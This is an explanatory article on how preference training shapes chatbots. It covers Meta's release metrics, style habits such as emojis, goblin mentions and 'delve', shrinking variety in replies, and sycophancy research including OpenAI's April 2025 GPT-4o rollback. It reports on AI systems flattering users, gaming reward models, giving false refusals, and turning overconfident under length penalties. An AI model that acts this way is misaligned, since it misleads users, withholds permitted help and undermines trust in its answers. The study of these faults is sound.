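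Those small differences add up. Raters preferred version 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4o 38.5% of the time. Applying the Bradley-Terry rule to the raters' later preferences for each new version predicts that version 7 would beat GPT-4o 44.7% of the time, close to the actual 46.2%. Using the reward model's win rates instead predicts 71%. The reward model correctly predicted that the chatbot was improving but greatly overestimated how much.

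Nie and colleagues used the rater comparisons before they had public traffic, and report none for versions after the launch. From then on, they relied on the automated tests and experiments with users.

### What the A/B tests measure

In each *A/B test*, Meta randomly assigns eligible users to the new version or the current one and compares their behaviour over seven days. Each group typically receives 10% of traffic. The test doesn't depend on the reward model's scores, so it can reveal faults that those scores miss.

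Nie and colleagues report *engagement breadth*, the average share of periods in which people use the product, and *engagement depth*, the average amount of use among those who use it at all. For example, suppose the periods are days and use is measured in messages sent. Over a week, one person in a group of four chats every day and sends 70 messages, one chats on two days and sends 10, and two never chat. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 2/7, 0 and 0, or 32%. Depth is 80 messages divided by two people, or 40. If the lighter user had never chatted, breadth would have fallen to 25%, but depth would have risen to 70. A version can therefore raise depth by driving away casual users, which is a good reason to report both measures.

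The next table gives the changes in breadth and depth for every version after the launch, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns give the pointwise reward model's win rates on conversations from the public and from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
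| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of these eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but their figures show that only six did, since version 8's breadth fell slightly. In four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains are larger than the margin of error. These gains are still substantial, especially version 14's 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth.

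Not all of the gains came from training on conversations. Version 9 let users request images, and in a separate comparison with a text-only chatbot, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about the same as the version's whole gain. Version 10 began sending images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its improvement.

### How version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest reward-model win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7%. On internal traffic it won only 43.7% of the time, so by that measure it was worse than version 11. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.6%, but the test didn't show the large improvement that the user-traffic win rate had suggested.

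Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The policy had learned to do well on the user traffic behind the reward model's training data, but not on other conversations. They also noticed that version 12 overused emojis. The pairwise reward model didn't clearly reveal the problem, since it rated version 12 better on user traffic 66.8% of the time. It had been trained on the same sort of human choices as the pointwise model, so it could easily make the same mistakes.

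After this failure, the developers decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%, because a very high win rate can mean that the policy has moved too far for the reward model to score it reliably. They also treat a large difference between user and internal traffic as a warning sign.

Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limit, but version 14 had a 68.1% win rate on user traffic with the pointwise model. Version 14 also did best on breadth, and version 11, which had reached 66.5%, did well too. A strict 65% limit would have blocked both versions.

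The gap between the two kinds of traffic separates the failure from the other versions more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, the next largest. But with only one clear failure, any exact threshold is a guess.

### Is the process self-correcting?

Nie and colleagues describe their process as "self-correcting" because faults that appeared in one version usually faded within the next few. The faults they tracked provide good evidence for this. False refusals on internal traffic rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 14.6% by version 15. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, despite a temporary rise in version 5.

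The developers made these corrections deliberately, by noticing a fault, changing the rating guidelines or the training data, and testing the result. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that the process depends on comprehensive monitoring. The term "self-correcting" therefore overstates how much the process does on its own.

The developers could miss a fault they weren't yet measuring, such as replies in the wrong language. Their results include no measure of whether the chatbot answered in the user's language until version 13, more than five months after the launch. That version matched the language of Hindi speakers in India only 62% of the time. After the developers collected examples of the failure and trained on them, the rate rose to 86% by version 15. Users may have been getting replies in the wrong language for months before this improvement.

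The benchmark results are also mixed. MATH contains difficult mathematics problems, MBPP contains short programming tasks, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Base Llama model | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0% | 35.4% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| MBPP | 86.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| IFEval | 87.5% | 59.2% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
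| MMLU | 83.6% | 72.3% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 17.5 points below its base model on MATH and 19.4 points below it on MBPP. By version 14, the MATH score had partly recovered, but the MBPP score had fallen further. Most of the rise in the IFEval score from 59.2% to 84.8%, which Nie and colleagues present as a substantial gain, reverses version 2's drop from the base model's score.

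The developers measured programming ability with MBPP, and the scores still got worse. This may not matter much in a chatbot that role-plays as a pirate, and they never set out to lead these benchmarks. Measuring a fault lets a team correct it, but only if they decide it is worth correcting.

Nie and colleagues list well-being among the purposes of Meta's product, but none of the release tests they describe measures whether the conversations do users any good, which may be what users care about most. People may send more messages because they are having fun, because they are lonely and talking to the chatbot instead of calling a friend, or because the chatbot needs three attempts to understand a request. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people are still glad a few months later that they spent the time.

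The A/B tests are good evidence that Meta made its chatbot more engaging, and they revealed that the reward model had badly overrated one version. But they can't show that users were better off, and a version that is bad for people can pass them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o shortly after favourable A/B tests, then had to withdraw it because it flattered users.

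## How small preferences become fixed habits of style

Version 12 of Meta's chatbot overused emojis, and other chatbots have overused bulleted lists, the word "delve" and metaphors about goblins. These are *style artefacts*, surface habits that training has amplified past the point where they help the reader. Raters may barely care whether a reply has an emoji, but the replies that win in one round shape the version that writes the next round's replies, so a slight preference can grow over many rounds.

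### A toy calculation

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot uses the phrase "great question" in 2% of its replies (all numbers here are made up). In each round, the developer draws random pairs of replies and keeps the one raters prefer from each pair. When only one reply in a pair contains the phrase, that reply wins 55% of the time. The next version then uses the phrase as often as the kept replies do.

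If p is the share of replies with the phrase, both replies contain it in p² of the pairs, and exactly one does in 2p(1 − p) of them. The next version's share is therefore

p' = p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.1p²

With a 75% win rate, the formula becomes p' = 1.5p − 0.5p².

| Win rate in mixed pairs | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5% |
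| 75% | 2% | 3.0% | 13.9% | 62% |

At 55%, the phrase needs about 40 rounds to reach half of all replies. It still gets there because nothing in the formula reduces its share.

Real training can amplify a small preference much more than picking winners from random pairs, as the toy model does. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 55% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If a reward model learns that gap and β is 0.1, the phrase's frequency rises from 2% to 13% in a single round under the formula for the best policy.

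Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The toy example keeps the win rate fixed, but people may tire of a phrase as it spreads, and growth stops if the win rate falls to 50%. It also leaves out that developers restart from older models, mix in other data and remove habits they notice. The example also assumes that the phrase causes the win, but in real data "great question" might appear in replies that people liked for their advice.

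### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit like this through several of the models behind ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. It didn't publish the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare.

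GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. This time OpenAI noticed that the creatures clustered in chats where the user had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The playful instructions could explain part of that difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. That figure is a share of datasets, not a win rate like the ones in the toy calculation, and OpenAI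 didn't say how much higher the scores were.

It also didn't say whether human judgements had gone into that reward. The case is good evidence that a reward can produce a verbal habit nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that raters liked mentions of goblins.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned creatures without them. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, and concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. This is plausible because the same parameters produce both kinds of reply, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the other. The rates themselves could still be very different. For example, a rate might triple from 3 in 100 to 9 in 100 with the Nerdy instructions, and from 3 in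 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 without them.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. Then GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI explains this with a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some playful outputs mention creatures, so creatures become more common. Developers then reuse some outputs as SFT examples, which makes the model even more likely to write about goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data confirmed this reuse, finding many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

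How much the reuse contributed can only be inferred, because OpenAI reported no experiment comparing a copy of the model trained with those examples to one trained without them. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause, so it may have learned from the faulty reward as well as from the contaminated examples, and either could have produced the increase.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees noticed that it often mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. An instruction like this suppresses the habit in one product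 but doesn't change the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back.

### Emojis that the reward model never saw

Nie and colleagues at Meta found that a habit can grow even when the reward model can't detect it. They removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding an emoji couldn't directly raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

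They attribute the rise in emojis to the earlier turns of the training conversations. A policy copies the style of those turns, so training it on chats full of emojis will make it write emojis too. If it also does this with real users, the next round's conversations will contain even more of them.

Copying is a good explanation for why the policy used emojis at all. It is less clear why emoji use grew during training, even though emojis were hidden from the reward model. Perhaps training strengthened copying in general, because replies that match the tone of a chat tend to score well. Or the reward model may have given high scores to the gushing sentences that usually come with emojis, even with the emojis removed. A second run on emoji-free conversations would help to separate these explanations, but Nie and colleagues don't report one.

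Meta's developers therefore try to counter the habit at several points, starting with a filter that removes preference pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis.

The developers also track a changing list of features, such as the number of emojis in a reply or whether it contains "I feel like...". For each feature, they compare the replies that raters chose with the ones they rejected, and the replies that rejection sampling kept with the ones it discarded. Suppose "OMG" appears in 6% of chosen replies and 4% of rejected ones. Replies with "OMG" then win roughly 60% of the pairs in which only one reply contains it, which the toy calculation suggests is enough to make the phrase spread. The developers repeat the measurements on the policy's own replies after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to see which stage caused a jump.

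Finally, the developers clean the text that the policy learns from. In one check, "OMG" accounted for 4.14%, "LOL" for 3.3% and "mind blown" for 3.2%, and 37% of the formatting was broken or unclosed. They wrote a program that removes or thins out such phrases and repairs the formatting in the SFT examples and in the conversations used for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in public traffic fell by 60%, although a program like this can only catch phrases that somebody has already noticed.

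Version 12 also failed to raise engagement. Emoji use fell after that version, once the developers had changed the rating guidelines and the mix of training data. The share of replies with emojis was still 238.5% higher in version 15 than in version 1, while the share with lists changed by only 13.7%. More emojis may suit a social chatbot, so the increase alone doesn't show that the remedies failed.

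### Why length is hard to correct

The habit of writing too much is hard to remove because longer replies are often better. Raters who prefer them may be judging well, but the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length as well as quality.

Dong and colleagues' wordy policy suggests that even a weak bias can matter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between reply length and score in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. Some of that correlation may reflect real quality, since longer replies can be better, but the rest is enough for a policy to exploit.

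The obvious remedy is to charge for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score:

new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With the length penalty λ set to 4, a 300-token reply loses 12 points and a 200-token reply loses 8, so the longer reply must score at least 4 points higher before the penalty to do as well. The researchers ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8.

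The penalty made replies shorter, as intended. It also made the model express more confidence than it should and answer fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test in which the model writes out its answers. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy didn't change during training, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores for several surface features at once, so blocking one pushes the policy toward the others. A policy that can no longer raise its score by explaining the structure of wool can still raise it by sounding certain. For example, dropping "check the label first, because some wool can't be washed" makes the reply shorter and more confident, but worse for anyone whose jumper is dry-clean only.

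A developer who checks only the length of the replies would call this penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of existing replies can reliably distinguish a remedy that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere or made the replies worse. This is because the side effect appears in the replies the policy writes after training with the new reward. They reviewed 30 published works on remedies and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting models, then measuring correctness and several other habits alongside the one the developer wanted to fix.

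Repeating the loop makes the bias toward length even harder to correct. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compared remedies over repeated rounds of DPO and found that two common length corrections reduced the bias only to a limited extent. The paper was also promoting its own method, which did better.

Length can distort measurements of other habits. A short reply has less room for lists and headings, so a length penalty can appear to reduce a model's overformatting. *BA-DPO* (2026) therefore adjusts its measure of formatting for differences in length.

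### "Delve", "nuanced" and the taste of raters

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward considered several possible reasons a chatbot uses certain words so often, including the influence of the people who rated its replies, the training algorithm, the sampling settings and an association between these words and scientific writing. They said it wouldn't be easy to work out how much each contributed.

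Juzek and Ward tested the idea directly in a later paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave two versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. One was the base model, and the other, Instruct, had gone through instruction tuning and DPO. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3. This comparison can't show that raters were responsible, because the two models differed in more than preference training.

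So the researchers ran an experiment with people. They built 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the words that Instruct favoured and the other with few. They recruited participants from Africa and Southeast Asia because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After removing people who rushed or failed attention checks, they had 4,039 choices from 213 people.

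Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. They call it highly significant based on a test that treats every choice as independent, although the same people judged the same 30 pairs. Their other analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the average differs from zero instead of from the 50% expected by chance. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which means chance alone would produce a gap this large from 50% about one time in eight.

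When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. A preference against the word can't explain why it became 84 times as common. Juzek and Ward, who hadn't planned this comparison, suggest that the word may have stood out. By 2025, people might have learned to associate it with chatbots, while earlier raters could have liked it. The researchers also removed abstracts containing any of 21 notorious words, including "delve", so the experiment didn't test those words.

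Even if the 52.4% is real, something would have to amplify the preference greatly. In the toy calculation, a phrase with that win rate rises from 2% to only 3.2% in ten rounds, and a rare word would need about 95 rounds to become 84 times as common. Reinforcement learning and DPO can amplify a preference more strongly than that. Other causes could also have contributed, such as SFT examples that already overused the word.

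Raters might also choose these words without liking them much. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. If so, giving raters more time might help more than hiring different ones. The evidence of amplification is somewhat better for formatting. Juzek and Ward cite earlier research in which slight preferences for things like bold text and emojis substantially changed a model's behaviour.

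### Why replies become more alike

Training can also make a model's replies more alike. If someone asks a chatbot several times for a joke about coffee, it may tell the same one each time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that an important cause is *typicality bias*, a preference among raters for text that feels familiar. The formula for the best policy shows how this could work. Suppose three jokes are equally funny, and the reference model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Raters slightly prefer the familiar, which adds 0.5 × ln(reference probability) to each joke's score. They choose the most common joke over the second 56% of the time and over the third 61% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy raises each reference probability to the power of 1 + 0.5/0.1, or 6, and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the most common joke now appears 95%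 of the time.

The reward model here learned exactly what the raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that preference data with this bias would reduce variety even with a perfect reward model and training method.

Researchers tested whether raters prefer familiar text by comparing their choices with the probabilities that base models gave the same replies. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, raters favoured the likelier replies across 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. This supports the idea, but likelier text may also be clearer or better organised, so choices between existing replies can't fully separate a preference for familiar text from a preference for good writing.

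There is also evidence that much of the loss happens before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

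| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Human preferences may have shaped those two models earlier, but no rater was choosing between replies at this stage. The Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources and lost less variety during SFT, then more during DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, so the comparison isn't completely clean, but it suggests that the source of the examples matters as well as the training method.

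Results from other models disagree about whether DPO reduces variety. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable two smaller models' stories were to an unrelated model. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising than its base model's after SFT and 24.0% less after DPO, so SFT again accounted for nearly all of the drop. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites a study that traced one model's stock story, featuring a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, so that model seems to have picked up the habit from its examples. Raters' preference for typical text probably contributes to the loss of variety, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weak.

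Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on the programming test MBPP and 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval. The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones and the trained models' to 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. A rater comparing two stories can't detect this loss, because the rater doesn't see that the next ten people will get nearly the same story.

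Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that models trained to write predictably also learn to reward predictable writing, which would make the problem worse for developers who replace raters with AI judges. When they asked which of two stories was better, their upper estimate was that training had moved a judge's choices towards the more predictable story by 2.7 percentage points on an average pair. They tested only two model families and ten prompts, so they could have missed a small shift. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length, which could reinforce the habit of writing too much. It also made them unreliable at judging which story was more *creative*. One judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

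Users can recover some variety by changing what they ask for. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after one such technique, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers at once worked about as well. Neither request changes the model, so someone who asks for one joke will probably still get the usual one.

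## Flattery: how approval rewards agreement

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Suppose the person with the stained jumper writes, "I always wash wool hot. That's fine, isn't it?" A chatbot that agrees will please them at first, but a hot wash can shrink the jumper. The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people sometimes rate agreement above accuracy, the reward model learns to do the same, and training pushes the policy towards answers that score higher. Researchers have tested each of these steps and found that people's preference for agreement over accuracy is fairly weak.

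### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. These models are long out of date. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined that feedback next.

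"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" took 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared for helpfulness, from data Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. It used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. It then predicted the rater's choice with a version of the Bradley-Terry rule in which a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as Anthropic's large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of what raters chose. But being more truthful also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

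Training can amplify even a six-point advantage. If the reference model agrees half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy agrees 92% of the time.

Counting agreement is a problem, though, because agreement is often right. If the user says that hot water shrinks wool, a good reply agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this to the Anthropic comparisons and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public on answers by different models, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

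| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In Anthropic's comparisons, much of this preference was for agreeing with people who were right. The more agreeable reply was favoured by 14.5 points when it answered a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when it answered a mistaken claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply to such mistaken claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

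Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation. What people reward depends on who is choosing, what the user has claimed, and how the developer words the task. That seems right, but the preference data could still encourage flattery, because a reward model trained on many examples of deserved agreement may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the three datasets to test it.

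### From the reward model to the chatbot

Sharma and colleagues tested the second step on Claude 2's reward model, which had learned partly from those Anthropic comparisons. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a bare correction of each. For each one, a language model wrote a correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception. The persuasive reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, which made the test demanding.

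The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because it favors detail, and the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so convincing wrong answers are a problem for human judges too.

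The evidence on the third step is mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an older model, the chosen replies repeated fewer of the user's mistakes and deferred less to the user's beliefs.

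Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when to expect each result. Take a conversation in which the user's claim is false, and let p be the share of the reference model's replies that agree with it. For the best policy under the usual objective,

change in share that agrees = p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, m_correct is the same average over the correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. A large β keeps the policy close to its reference, and the sign then depends on which group has the higher average score. With a small β, the averages depend mostly on the few highest-scoring replies.

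That difference can reverse the outcome. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time, and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the rest are so persuasive that they score 2. Corrections therefore score higher on average, at 1 compared with 0.2 for agreeing replies. Training with β at 1 reduces the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 38%, but with β at 0.1 it raises the share to 99.95%, and nearly all of those replies are the persuasive ones.

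Shapira and colleagues also ran computational experiments. They found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would move.

### Agreement that raters didn't teach

Sycophancy may also have sources other than human preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training on text and example replies had probably contributed. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that sycophancy increased with model size, although the researchers saw no clear reason for this. Perhaps a network that learns to continue text also learns that answers tend to suit the person they are written for, and larger networks learn this better.

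Developers can also cause sycophancy by asking for qualities that sound harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Although their request didn't mention sycophancy, the social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Llama model, with a language model grading replies by these rubrics. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasised the value and the other its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the second. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. Models trained to emphasise a value agreed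 inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

No human rater took part in this training, so the rubrics alone caused the difference. But the effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. They cite a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

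The rival explanations are compatible, because earlier training supplies some agreement and the reward then determines whether it increases. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, if p is zero, the reference model never agrees with the false claim and training has nothing to amplify. But in the example with the persuasive replies, a reference model that agreed only 1% of the time would end up agreeing 96% of the time with β at 0.1.

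### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

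The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included better use of user feedback, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and newer data. OpenAI trains with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

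A made-up example shows how adding one signal can have such an effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeable reply, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 point below. If the primary signal gets 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal gets 10%, the correction scores 0.35 points higher overall (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1). If the split is 60% to 40%, the correction scores 0.1 points lower. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each reply half the time, this change in weights alone reduces how often the chatbot corrects the user from 97% to 27%, even though the primary signal still has most of the weight.

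OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used or say exactly what the primary signal measured. It thought thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Meta's developers saw a related problem when many thumbs-up ratings went to friendly farewells. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

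Later research makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, either alone or after a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models weren't just reacting to a longer prompt. However, the users were synthetic, and a tidy profile is a stronger cue than the scattered notes a memory feature may hold.

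OpenAI went ahead with the release after testing the new version. Its offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

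The company therefore had to choose between trusting good metrics and heeding a few people's unease. It trusted the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings makes the chatbot flatter them, and a test that counts the same kind of rating shows an improvement.

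Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of personalities, one of which, Nerdy, later led ChatGPT to mention goblins often in its replies.

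The fuller account, published on 2 May, promised changes to how OpenAI decides on a release:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some versions go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
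- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

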